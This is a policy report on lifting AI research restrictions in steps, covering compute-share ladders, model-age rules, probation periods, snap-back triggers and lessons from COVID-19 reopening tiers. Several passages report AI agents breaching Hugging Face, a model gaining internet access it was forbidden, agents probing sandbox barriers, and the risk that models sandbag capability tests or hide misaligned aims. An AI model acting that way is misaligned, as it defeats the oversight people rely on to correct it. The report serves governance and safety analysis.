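# Lifting AI research restrictions in stages, with probation periods and snap-back clauses

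## What staged relaxation means and which AI restrictions it could apply to

Staged relaxation means lifting a restriction on AI research one step at a time and watching what happens after each step. A restriction here is a binding limit on AI research or development, such as a halt to training new models or a cap on the computing power used to train them. Once the danger behind a restriction seems to have eased, though nobody can be sure it has, the government or company that imposed it has to decide whether to lift it in stages, keep it, drop it all at once, or let it expire on a date set in advance.

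Dropping the restriction all at once relies on a single judgment that the danger has passed. An expiry date relies on the same kind of judgment, made months earlier with less evidence. Keeping the restriction avoids that risk, but then nobody learns how developers and their models would behave without it. Staged relaxation is an attempt to learn this at low risk, though the risk is harder to judge for AI than for a bridge.

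### Steps, probation and snap-back

Suppose inspectors find cracks in a road bridge and the council closes it. After repairs, the council reopens it to cars, later to vans, and finally to lorries. Each of these levels is a step, and higher steps allow more freedom. The bridge stays on each step for a probation period of at least a month while engineers watch it. Before vans may cross, the bridge must meet a release condition, which is that an inspection finds no new cracking. A gauge also measures the width of the old cracks. This width is an indicator, a quantity the engineers use to judge whether the step is safe. The trigger is a widening of half a millimetre, at which the bridge closes the same night under a rule the council passed before reopening it. The council then has to vote to reopen the bridge, whereas without the rule it would have had to vote to close it. This automatic return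 to a restriction is a snap-back, a term best known from the sanctions clause of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran.

For AI, each step might let a developer use a larger share of its computing power for capability research, which is work meant to make AI systems more capable, as opposed to safety research or serving customers. For example, the limit could start at 0%, rise to 5%, 15% and 30%, and then be removed. This report calls that sequence the example ladder.

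Compute means computing power, measured in chips or in the number of arithmetic operations a job takes. A training run is the long computation that produces a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the software adjusts the weights by having the model predict enormous quantities of text and other data. Reinforcement learning (RL) usually follows. The model attempts tasks, and the software strengthens whatever behaviour earned a good score. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or do a job. The same chips can do all of this, and much of the work in RL consists of running the model, which makes it harder for a regulator to limit training without affecting customers.

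### Why automated research is the special worry

An AI developer may be working with different models by the end of a probation period, because developers now use AI to do AI research. Models write the code, run the experiments and help build their successors. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, which *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes as a model's ability to build better versions of itself without human guidance. Even without recursive self-improvement, if AI speeds up research moderately, progress can accelerate while a relaxation step is still being tested.

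METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 studying how AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It estimated that the company's benchmark scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* It attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. It also listed three unreleased models whose training runs finished in July, in August to September, and in September to October. At that pace, a model tested at the start of a three-month probation period could have two successors by the end, unless the rules for that stage forbid them.

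The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other laboratories' models. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the researchers found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

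At 1.9 times the old rate, a developer makes as much progress in a 60-day probation period as it used to make in 114 days. At the ends of the wider range, the equivalent is 66 or 174 days. These figures assume a developer under no limit, and a limit on compute would presumably lower them. But METR was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. A step that allows capability research 5% of the compute may therefore permit more research in its third month than in its first, because the models that help with the work have improved.

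### Restrictions that could come off in steps

Restrictions on AI research come in several forms, some in force at a company and others only on paper:

- A halt to training stops all new runs or all runs above some size, as when Anthropic put off pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January, a delay that it will extend if progress on safety falls short, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.
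- A cap on training compute limits the size of any single run. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, require approval and monitoring between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, and leave smaller runs alone.
- A minimum share of compute for customers or for safety work squeezes capability research indirectly, by leaving it only the remainder.
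- A minimum age for models makes a developer wait before a new model may help to build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days that an agency could extend, with safety work exempt, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.
- A ceiling on capability forbids systems beyond a certain level until safeguards catch up. OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits of this type on 30 November, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported, with the first threshold resting on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

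A regulator can relax a cap, a share or an age by degrees because each is a number. To lift a halt in steps, the regulator must first convert it into a numerical limit, as the example ladder does by letting capability research resume at 5%. Even a cap that nobody changes gradually loosens, and it does so without a probation period or a release condition. Scher and colleagues note that the capability of models trained with a given amount of compute rises rapidly over time, because algorithms and data improve.

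### The legal position at the end of 2026

Several bills in the US Congress would let the federal government suspend or shut down AI systems. In late November, Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, noted that none of them had become law.

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would allow the Department of Homeland Security to order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), a system is covered if its training cost over $100 million in computing and an operator offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The bill covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. This leaves a large gap, because the bill as drafted would do little about research inside a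 developer, where a restriction on AI research has to work. Two days before the bill was introduced, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached the AI platform Hugging Face, and that breach began inside a test of an unreleased model.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) goes much further. It would stop the training and modification of systems at or above 10<sup>25</sup> operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. This release condition is odd because it depends on the regulator's readiness and not on what anyone has learned about the models. A licensing system would follow the pause. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes government authorisation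 for developing advanced models and a power to order dangerous systems off the internet or out of operation. Superintelligence would remain permanently illegal. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reported that both versions remained in committee and that Senator Bernie Sanders intends to revive the legislation when the new Congress convenes in January. A separate Senate draft would create a duty of care for AI firms and a federal power to block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

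The November elections made such bills more likely to pass, but their prospects are still not good. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But President Trump opposes binding AI regulation, and overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Wiblin expects that to be hard at the current level of concern, though he lists kill switches among the few measures that might attract majorities that large.

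State laws require less. According to Tam's summary, large developers in California have had to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later, Illinois adds yearly outside audits from 2028, and Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection. These disclosures and audits could supply evidence for a staged relaxation, but they don't give states the power to halt research. The European Union's AI Act restricts products more than research. Article 93 lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, but Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market.

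Most of the restrictions that could be lifted in late 2026 are ones that American developers have placed on themselves, including OpenAI's September pause in training and testing its most capable models. Diario TI reports that Amodei presents Anthropic's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. A company that writes a snap-back clause into such a measure can also remove the clause.

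### An early proposal with a resumption stage

How a pause should end has received little attention. One early treatment is *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. It proposed that developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities and pause whenever a model fails. Other developers, once notified, would pause similar work. An investigation would follow, and everyone would resume only after reaching "certain safety thresholds".

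The paper covers the resumption stage in two paragraphs. Its most useful idea is that the threshold for resuming could be higher than the threshold for pausing, so a model that failed one set of tests would have to pass a harder and more varied set before research resumed. This makes sense because, with a single threshold, small differences between tests could repeatedly move a model near the line in and out of a pause. The paper also lists possible decision-makers: each developer alone, the developers by vote, an auditor, or a regulator. But Alaga and Schuett leave the threshold values out of scope, and they expect the decision to need case-by-case discretion. They describe resumption as a single event, with no intermediate levels of research and no period of observation afterwards. A later test failure would start a new pause, which is something like a snap-back, but the scheme includes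 no monitoring between tests.

### The case for and against steps

Lifting a restriction in steps limits the damage of a mistake and yields information. On the example ladder, if the judgment that the danger has passed is wrong, the error may become apparent while capability research has 5% of the developer's compute instead of all of it. The people in charge also know more when they consider raising the share to 15% than they did when they allowed 5%.

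Relaxing restrictions in small steps reveals a danger only if it shows up at small scale, and some of the dangers at issue may not. Wiblin worries about systems that are misaligned, meaning they pursue aims their developers did not intend, and are able to hide it. Such a model would look fine at every step until it no longer needed to hide its aims. A small step also doesn't guarantee small damage, because a model trained on 5% of the compute still exists after the permitted share returns to zero.

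People who would rather drop the restriction at once object to the delay. A developer on the example ladder serves a probation period at 5%, at 15% and at 30%. If each lasted 60 to 90 days, the three would take six to nine months. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei calls even a six-week delay "very substantial". He reasons that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A firm that went through the stages alone could fall behind its American rivals, and if all American firms did so, the country could lose much of its lead. The loss is smaller than under a full halt, because some research continues on every step above zero, and smaller still if rivals face the same ladder. According to Anews, OpenAI gave the competitive harm from its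 own pause as a reason for common standards.

People who would rather keep the restriction worry about the evidence for lifting it, because a release condition gives developers a target to aim at. Alaga and Schuett warn that a company testing its own models may, deliberately or not, run the tests in a way that keeps the results below the danger line. They also warn that a developer that has fallen behind might be tempted to trigger a pause so it can catch up. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. He would still require such reports, with independent audits, but he wants to know how they would be enforced.

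False reassurance can arise without any gaming. Anthropic assessed the risks from AI that automates research in its August 2026 Risk Report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. METR could not say for certain, despite having unusually good access. It published the review on 5 November, nearly four months after 15 July. A developer serving 90-day probation periods from 15 July would have become eligible for its next step three weeks before the review was published.

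## Dividing a restriction into steps and choosing their order

A regulator who lifts a restriction in steps has to decide what each step will change. In the example ladder, each step changes the share of compute that capability research may use. A regulator could also release one type of work at a time, let developers use newer or more capable models in their research, or let some organisations proceed before others. The choice affects how easy a breach would be to notice and how much of a step the regulator could later undo.

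Some of the most specific ideas are in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals from August 2026. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI might develop, wrote them in under a week, after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development.

### Four ways to divide a restriction

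A limit on compute is the easiest to put into numbers. It can be a fixed amount or a share of the developer's total. If the limit is a share and the developer doubles its total by buying more chips, 15% of the new total is as much as 30% of the old one, so the developer has in effect moved up a step on the example ladder without meeting a release condition. A fixed amount prevents that, although better algorithms still get more out of it over time. A share also does little to limit the size of a single run. Over a 90-day probation period, 5% of a developer's compute equals four and a half days' use of all of it, and the developer could use that whole amount on one model. A regulator worried about large runs needs a separate cap on them.

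A large training run is hard to hide completely because developers prefer to put the chips for it in one place with fast connections between them, but it is easier to hide what the chips are doing. The AI Futures Project would have embedded auditors, outside examiners with employee-level access inside a developer, check that the computing a company reports as serving customers is really used for that. The project thinks that interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers might be sufficient if the penalties were harsh enough. A friendly customer could also use the model to generate training data and send it back to the developer, so the project would have developers agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside and not to train on customer data.

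Taking compute back is quick because the chips can go back to serving customers the same day. But the developer keeps any models it trained in the meantime, and can go on using them unless the rules also cover their use.

Dividing a restriction by type of work means releasing, for example, evaluations before RL training, or training in a sealed environment before training with internet access. This can target a danger more closely than dividing by share of compute, since a model may need very little compute to attack another company's systems. Breaches are harder to notice, though, because an auditor has to read code, logs and outputs, and may still disagree with the developer about what a job was for. If something goes wrong, the regulator can stop one kind of work and leave the rest running, but it can't undo what researchers have already learned from the work it stops.

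A third approach lets developers train new models but limits which models may help with the research, based on either age or capability. Age is simple to check, since a developer's records will show when a training run finished, though the regulator would have to decide whether further training resets a model's age. Capability has to be tested, and a developer could train a model to do badly on the tests. With either limit, auditors would have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks this is feasible after some trial and error. Undoing the step means moving researchers back to an older model, which is easy if the developer has kept that model running. But the code the newer model wrote stays in use, and if the model sabotaged any of it, someone has to find the damage.

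A regulator can also decide who may proceed. It could let the developer with the best safeguards resume research first, or allow a few customers or employees to use a finished model. In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI paused the use of a new model inside the company after incidents during long tasks, and rebuilt the safeguards around it. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can see which accounts are using it and close them immediately. But it can't recall downloaded or stolen copies of the weights, or make a user forget a software flaw that the model found.

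Choosing who may proceed also invites favouritism. The AI Futures Project argues that a compute limit applies equally to every frontier company, so a government can't use it to punish one it dislikes. A company could bribe officials to ignore a breach, but this would be easier to detect than a biased judgment about the company's safety. A list of approved developers is open to the same abuse as other case-by-case judgments, unless the regulator publishes a test that any developer can pass.

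### The AI Futures Project's proposals

The AI Futures Project starts with a temporary pause because it is the simplest step to enforce. The government would require companies to use all their compute for outside customers' inference and leave any spare chips idle. Companies could keep earning money from their existing models but would have no compute to train new ones. A little progress would still be possible, since companies might stockpile generated data for later training and their staff could find ways to make inference more efficient. The pause would also stop safety research that needs compute. The project would like to exempt that research but thinks an exemption would be hard to police. It sees the pause as a stopgap until the government has the means to let training resume, and would skip it if catastrophic capabilities seemed far enough away.

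Its next proposal would allow some research again. Companies would use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else, including capability experiments, training runs and the models that help with them.

The 25% has an unusual condition that companies must publish the code and results. Without this condition, an auditor would have to separate safety research from capability research, and the project expects most research to be a mixture of the two. Publication removes much of the reason to cheat, because a company that used its safety compute for capability research would pay for the chips and then share the benefit with its competitors. A company could also meet the 25% requirement by donating the compute to safety nonprofits.

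If companies had to publish everything, they may not want to use their best production code in experiments, because rivals would read it, and safety research on outdated code may be less useful. The AI Futures Project would therefore let them withhold certain material agreed in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask the auditors for more exceptions, and the auditors would see the full records and make sure that any capability advance was still published.

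The project recommends starting at about 5% rather than going straight to 25%. A share that small would do no great harm even if companies spent all of it on capability research. The government would then adjust the publication rules until the work seemed to be producing safety advances without much capability progress, and only then raise the share. This is staged relaxation on a small scale, and it suggests that an early step should be small enough for the result to be tolerable even if the safeguard failed completely.

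Some of the safety research would still help capabilities. In its modelling, the project assumes that the 25% spent on safety research helps capabilities as much as another 5% spent on them directly. Under that assumption, a nominal limit of 5% would in effect be a limit of 10%.

The government would also measure the capability of each company's models, including unreleased ones, and adjust the minimum shares for customers and safety research as the models improved. The project suggests using something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, and adding some private tests to make it harder to game. These adjustments would help because a fixed share of compute produces more research as the models doing the research get better. Suppose that better models make each chip 50% more productive, and that progress is proportional to chips times productivity.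 A developer limited to 5% would then have to drop to about 3.3% to keep progress at the same rate. Companies would have a motive to make their models underperform on the tests. According to the project, auditors could probably catch this by training the models further on AI research tasks and by checking the developer's work for signs of deliberate underperformance.

As an alternative to the compute minimums, the AI Futures Project proposes allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to conduct or assist AI research. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is a much shorter version of the same idea. Under the nine-month rule, the three unreleased Anthropic models that METR listed could not be used for AI research until later dates: the first until April 2027, the second until May or June, and the third until June or July.

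The age rule and the compute minimums slow research at different times. A constant share of compute gains most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. The project's priority is extra time later, when a mistake would be more dangerous and capable models could help more with safety. According to its modelling, the age rule allows faster progress at lower capability levels and slower progress at higher ones. The rule also has more effect if AI research is accelerating rapidly, so people who doubt that it will have less reason to object, because they should expect the rule to slow research only slightly. The public would also probably get to use a model before it helped to build the next one.

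One weakness of the age rule for a staged relaxation, which the project does not discuss at length, is that it makes models available after a fixed time regardless of what anyone has learned about them. A model that finished training in January would become available for research in October, even if it had done badly in evaluations or nobody had evaluated it. A regulator could fix this by making nine months the minimum wait and adding a release condition.

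The project ultimately favors a limit on risk itself. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's work would cause an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to stay below a set figure, such as 1% a month. A developer could then earn more freedom by choosing safer methods, and would have to do more than slow down if its models misbehaved. The project acknowledges that 1% is enormously high by aviation standards. It also warns that companies might pressure the assessors and that a hostile government could misuse their judgments. It recommends taking on its proposals roughly from easiest to hardest, with the risk limit last.

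### Filling in the example ladder

The bottom two steps of the example ladder come from the pause and the 70/25/5 split. The rest of the table below is illustrative, and no experiment supports choosing 15% or 30% over other numbers.

| Step | Minimum for outside customers | Minimum for published safety research | Maximum for capability research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% step | 70% | 25% | 5% |
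| 15% step | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| 30% step | 45% | 25% | 30% |
| No limit | none | none | any share |

At the 15% and 30% steps, the additional compute for capability research comes from the share reserved for customers. Taking it from safety research instead would protect the developer's revenue, but safety research would then shrink just as the models became more capable. If safety research always helps capabilities as much as the AI Futures Project assumes, the three middle steps are equivalent to limits of 10%, 20% and 35%. The move from 5% to 15% would then roughly double the effective limit rather than triple it, and the move from the halt to the 5% step would raise it from zero to 10% rather than 5%.

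A cautious regulator could add a step between them, with 95% for customers, 5% for published safety research and nothing for capability research. The 5% follows the project's suggestion for the initial safety share. If all of the safety work turned out to be disguised capability research, the developer would have as much capability research as the next step openly allows.

The final step is much bigger than the others. At 30%, the developer still has to reserve 70% of its compute for other purposes. Removing the limit frees all of that at once, along with any unused chips the developer has accumulated. A regulator could add steps at 50% and 70%, but this would require two more probation periods.

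### OpenAI's halts and restarts, July to October 2026

OpenAI restricted its own research and then lifted the restrictions several times in 2026, mostly by type of work. The first halt came after agents that OpenAI was testing breached Hugging Face in July. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It fairly soon restored a more limited way of executing code. Staff then reviewed the workloads one at a time, allowing some to resume under the new controls and requiring changes to others.

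On 7 August OpenAI added a restriction based on a model's capability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which capabilities require stronger safeguards. A model at this level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the framework had committed the company to pausing model development at the Critical level. OpenAI paused only the internal work with Astra that did not yet meet new, stricter security requirements, and continued the rest.

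By 18 August OpenAI had also paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and its largest planned RL run was still on hold. Meanwhile, it ran smaller training jobs and evaluations to see how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. Many other jobs were waiting to move into more secure computing environments, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a significant number of Astra and cyber-related workloads remained paused. OpenAI said the cost and the delay to its research were great but gave no figures.

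The large RL run restarted on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September. So OpenAI did not release work strictly in order of size, although it used small runs to prepare for the large one. It handled outside access to Astra separately and planned to offer the model's advanced cyber abilities first to a small group of testers, then to more people doing defensive work.

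In September OpenAI halted frontier training again, after a research model gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, but OpenAI's own announcement of 23 October, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), gives 20 September. The company's accompanying post, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, supports the later date. The Tribune quotes it as saying that training restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start of the pause on 20 September.

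During the pause, OpenAI used teams of agents running on its most cyber-capable models to look for weaknesses in its research environments. They found several, and the company made repairs. On 1 October it resumed RL training, without live internet access, and internal use of its frontier models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, which had also found weaknesses in an earlier review, had not verified OpenAI's repairs to its production safeguards.

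The October ban on internet access largely repeated an earlier step, with stronger barriers. According to the announcement that ETV Bharat reproduces, OpenAI had already replaced the live internet with a stored copy of the web, and the September incident was a failure of that arrangement. The incident happened 23 days after the large run restarted, which shows how soon a safeguard can fail after a return to larger-scale work, though not that the restart caused the failure.

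OpenAI has not published a condition for starting the next step. Training will stay offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company did not explain what those safeguards would look like. In mid-November, OpenAI still thought training without live internet access was the responsible approach.

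OpenAI has since described a more regular sequence for individual models in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Each model begins in a closed research environment, then goes to employees for practical work, and finally to outside users, with a safety review required before each move. A sequence like this, which limits where each model may operate, could run alongside the example ladder, which limits how much capability research a developer may do. A developer that had reached the 30% step would still have to start every new model in the closed environment, which matters because a good record with one model is weak evidence about its successor.

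### The Commerce Department's restriction on two Anthropic models

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted access to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It eased the restriction in steps based on who could have access, first giving a partial authorisation to selected US firms and then lifting the restriction on 30 June.

The department limited access to the models but not research. This is reasonable if the danger lies in what customers might do with a model, but it leaves the same gap as the AI Kill Switch Act, which would do little about research inside a developer. A regulator could keep outside customers on the lowest step for a year while the developer trained several stronger models.

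The partial authorisation also lasted less than a month, since the whole sequence took place in June. It is an example of a government lifting a restriction in stages, but it offers little evidence about what a longer period with selected users would have revealed.

### Which steps should come first

One possible rule is to release the most reversible activity first. The regulator knows least at the beginning, so mistakes should be easiest to undo then. Applying the rule means distinguishing how quickly someone can stop an activity from how much it leaves behind. A developer can stop almost any job on its own computers within minutes. Running an existing model in a sealed environment leaves little behind, but training may leave a new model. If the model could reach the internet, it may have damaged someone else's systems, and stopping the job won't repair them. Publishing a model's weights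 is close to irreversible.

This suggests starting with existing models in sealed environments, then allowing small training runs, then large ones, and leaving live internet access and the release of weights until the end. OpenAI's sequence in August was broadly similar. It restored a limited form of code execution early, used small runs to prepare for the largest, and was still withholding live internet access from training in November. Its restart on 1 October fits the rule less well, because OpenAI resumed training and the internal use of existing models on the same day. Under a strict version of the rule, it would have resumed internal use first and watched that for a while before any training, although its agents had already spent part of the pause testing the barriers.

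The Commerce Department's sequence fits the rule in one respect, because withdrawing access from a few selected firms is easier than withdrawing it from everyone. But the rule would also require the department to consider what those firms could do with the models before losing access, and limiting access to a few firms doesn't necessarily make it safe.

A regulator that starts with the most reversible activity may learn very little about dangers that appear only in large runs. OpenAI's safeguards failed in September after weeks of smaller-scale work and a careful review. Reversibility is still a good basis for choosing the first step, but success there is only weak evidence that the riskier steps are safe. A regulator should try to test for some of the later dangers during the earlier steps, for example by checking whether models attempt to escape while they are still in a sealed environment.

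Another rule is to release safety work first. OpenAI did this when it moved safety and alignment workloads ahead of others in August. The argument is that a regulator needs safety research to decide whether later steps are justified. A halt that also stops this research could leave the regulator no better informed at the end than at the start.

The main objection is that safety research and capability research are hard to separate. OpenAI's account of its alignment work includes improving its reward models, the systems that score a model's behaviour during RL. Better scoring can discourage a model from cheating and also make it more useful to paying customers. The developer knows much more than the regulator about which purpose matters most, and it benefits from calling the work safety research. The AI Futures Project's answers are its publication requirement and audits. Auditors would check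 that the work is safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by applying any capability findings to its best models. The government would then adjust the safety share according to the estimated gain.

Publication seems better for an early step, because it doesn't depend on an auditor guessing a developer's motives. But it weakens the incentive to cheat without removing it. A company well ahead of its rivals might accept sharing some results if it could otherwise do no capability research. That is a reason to keep the safety share small at first, as the project recommends.

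A related problem is how to count the computing power used for monitoring. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitored. If a developer at the 5% step spent its entire capability allowance on inference, monitoring at that rate would take another 1% of its total compute. Counting this as safety research would leave less real safety research in the 25%, while counting it as capability research would give the developer a reason to monitor less. A separate allowance for monitoring would avoid both problems, provided auditors could check it.

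A more serious objection to putting safety work first is that it can itself be dangerous, and can even be the least reversible work on the list. The July breach began in an evaluation of how well models could carry out cyberattacks. Developers run such evaluations partly to learn what precautions a model needs, so a blanket exemption for safety work could easily have covered it. In September, OpenAI tested its barriers with agents that deliberately looked for ways out. According to the company's post, quoted by The Tribune, weaknesses they found allowed agents to reach the live internet.

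In August, OpenAI gave safety work priority for moving into the secure environments but did not let it resume until it had moved, which was more careful than exempting it. The Commerce Department's case does not really test this rule, because authorising a firm does not separate its safety work from its other uses of a model. OpenAI's plan to extend Astra's advanced cyber abilities to people doing defensive work would be a closer equivalent.

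The two rules work better together if the regulator uses reversibility to decide which activities to permit and safety to decide which of those goes first. On the example ladder, a regulator could begin with the extra step of 5% for published safety research, done in sealed environments. Tests that gave a model any route to the live internet would have to wait, even if their purpose was safety. The next step could allow 5% for capability research under the same conditions, with a cap on the size of each run so that the developer couldn't save up its allowance for one very large model. Live internet access would need its own release condition, so a developer wouldn't gain it just by reaching the 15% or 30% step.

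## Deciding how long each probation period should last

A probation period has to last long enough for a mistake to show. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments could estimate this delay fairly well. People who caught the virus in a newly reopened restaurant usually developed symptoms about five days later. Getting a test and a result took a few more days, and it took several rounds of infection before a rise stood out from normal variation. A relaxation therefore took roughly two to four weeks to affect the case numbers. California and England both designed reopening schemes around this delay, though they chose different periods.

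### California's tiers, 2020–21

California's Blueprint for a Safer Economy sorted the state's counties into four tiers. It used two measures: the number of new cases per day, averaged over a week and adjusted for how much testing the county did, and the percentage of tests that came back positive. The State of California (2020) gave these thresholds in November 2020:

| Tier | Daily new cases per 100,000 people | Positive tests | Indoor businesses |
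|---|---|---|---|
| 1, purple | More than 7.0 | More than 8.0% | Many non-essential ones closed |
| 2, red | 4.0 to 7.0 | 5.0 to 8.0% | Some non-essential ones closed |
| 3, orange | 1.0 to 3.9 | 2.0 to 4.9% | Some open with modifications |
| 4, yellow | Less than 1.0 | Less than 2.0% | Most open with modifications |

According to the California Department of Public Health, a county had to stay in its tier for at least three weeks and meet the next tier's criteria for two weeks in a row before it could move to a less restrictive one. The two weeks could fall within the three, so they didn't necessarily lengthen the wait, but they stopped a county from moving after one lucky week. The department's *COVID 19 County Tier Adjudication Request* explains that the minimum period was meant to show how each change affected the spread of the disease.

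LexBlog's *Chamber of Secrets Unlocked* (2020) adds that a county could move only one tier at a time, even if its figures qualified it to skip one, and that it was placed in the stricter tier if its two measures fell in different tiers. A county that started in purple therefore needed at least nine weeks to reach yellow. Two consecutive weeks of worse figures sent a county back down, and it then had three days to make the closures the stricter tier required.

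The weekly assessments began on 8 September 2020. Ten weeks later, the rules for moving counties to stricter tiers proved too slow. Case rates rose by about 50% in the first week of November, according to the City of Irvine, and on 16 November the state applied what it called an emergency brake. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom Announces New Immediate Actions to Curb COVID-19 Transmission* (2020) lists 39 counties that moved back: 28 to purple, nine to red and two to orange. These moves put 94.1% of Californians in purple, the strictest tier, from the next day. Salazar (2020), in *Newsom considering curfew as CA COVID-19 cases spike*, counted 40 counties, 11 of which dropped two tiers at once.

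The state also changed its rules so that officials could move a county on any day of the week, by more than one tier, and after one week of bad data instead of two (CASBO, *Gov Newsom Applies Emergency Brakes on States Blueprint for Reopening a Safer*, 2020). Counties had to comply the following day.

Under the original rules, a county needed 14 days of bad figures before it moved down a tier. The figures were also out of date when the state used them. The tier assignments of 12 January 2021, for example, relied on data for the week ending 2 January, ten days earlier. With that lag and the three days for compliance, the total delay was roughly 27 days from the start of the first bad week. If cases grow by 50% a week, they multiply by about 4.8 in that time. With one week of data and compliance the next day, the delay falls to 18 days and cases multiply by about 2.8.

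Even the faster rules did not contain the winter wave. On 3 December the state announced a further stay-at-home order for any region with less than 15% of its intensive care capacity available (State of California, *Blueprint for a Safer Economy*, 2021). The three-week minimum may have been adequate for judging a single relaxation under ordinary conditions. But a minimum period should apply only to loosening restrictions, because a regulator that must also wait several weeks before tightening them lets the problem grow.

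### England's roadmap, 2021

England used longer periods, leaving at least five weeks between steps. Four weeks were for the effects to appear in the data, and one was to give businesses notice of the next change. The UK government's *COVID-19 Response – Spring 2021*, published that February, set out four steps from lockdown to the removal of legal limits on social contact. Schools reopened on 8 March, non-essential shops and outdoor restaurants on 12 April, and indoor restaurants on 17 May. The last step was due on 21 June.

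Before each step, ministers had to be satisfied on four tests:

- The vaccination programme was still going well.
- Vaccines were reducing hospital admissions and deaths.
- Infection rates did not threaten to overwhelm hospitals.
- New variants of the virus had not fundamentally changed the risks.

The dates were the earliest possible ones. On 14 June the government postponed the final step to 19 July because the country had not met the fourth test, as the Delta variant spread much faster than earlier ones. England therefore spent nine weeks on the third step instead of five. Public Health England had classed Delta as a variant of concern on 6 May, 11 days before the third step, but ministers still judged that the country had passed the tests for that step.

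The test on variants is the most useful one for AI. It required ministers to check whether the virus they had been monitoring was still the one they faced. A regulator of AI research has the same problem when a developer finishes a new model halfway through a probation period.

England's longer interval also suits a reopening that was meant to be permanent. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, wanted it to be "cautious but irreversible", and the roadmap had no automatic way to reimpose restrictions, while California routinely moved counties back to stricter tiers. A scheme that can reverse a step quickly doesn't need to test it for as long. For AI research, a regulator should probably choose a period closer to England's, because reimposing a restriction doesn't remove a model that the developer has already trained.

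### Whether the tiers worked

Neither California nor England tried different minimum periods in different places, so we can't tell from their experience whether three weeks was better than five. Researchers have done more to measure whether tiers reduced infections.

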